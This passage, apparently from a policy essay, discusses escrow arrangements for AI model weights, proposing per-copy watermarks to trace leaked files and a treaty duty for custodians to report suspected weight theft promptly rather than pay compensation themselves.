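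After a theft, it would be hard to prove whose copy had been stolen. The developer, three stores and several ministries might all have identical copies, and each holder would blame the others. The developer could mark each deposited copy with small, harmless differences so that a leaked file could be traced to its source. Mistral's leaked model carried a watermark of this kind. The marks would have to be hard to remove, and they would identify the source only if someone found the stolen copy.

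An intelligence service that stole the weights would have every reason to hide its copy, so compensation would depend heavily on the custodian admitting that something had gone wrong. In proposals for American legislation, Anthropic (2026) classes the unauthorised removal of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. An escrow treaty should oblige the custodian to report even a suspected theft to the developer within days. It should not require the custodian to pay compensation from its own budget, because its managers would then be tempted to say nothing.
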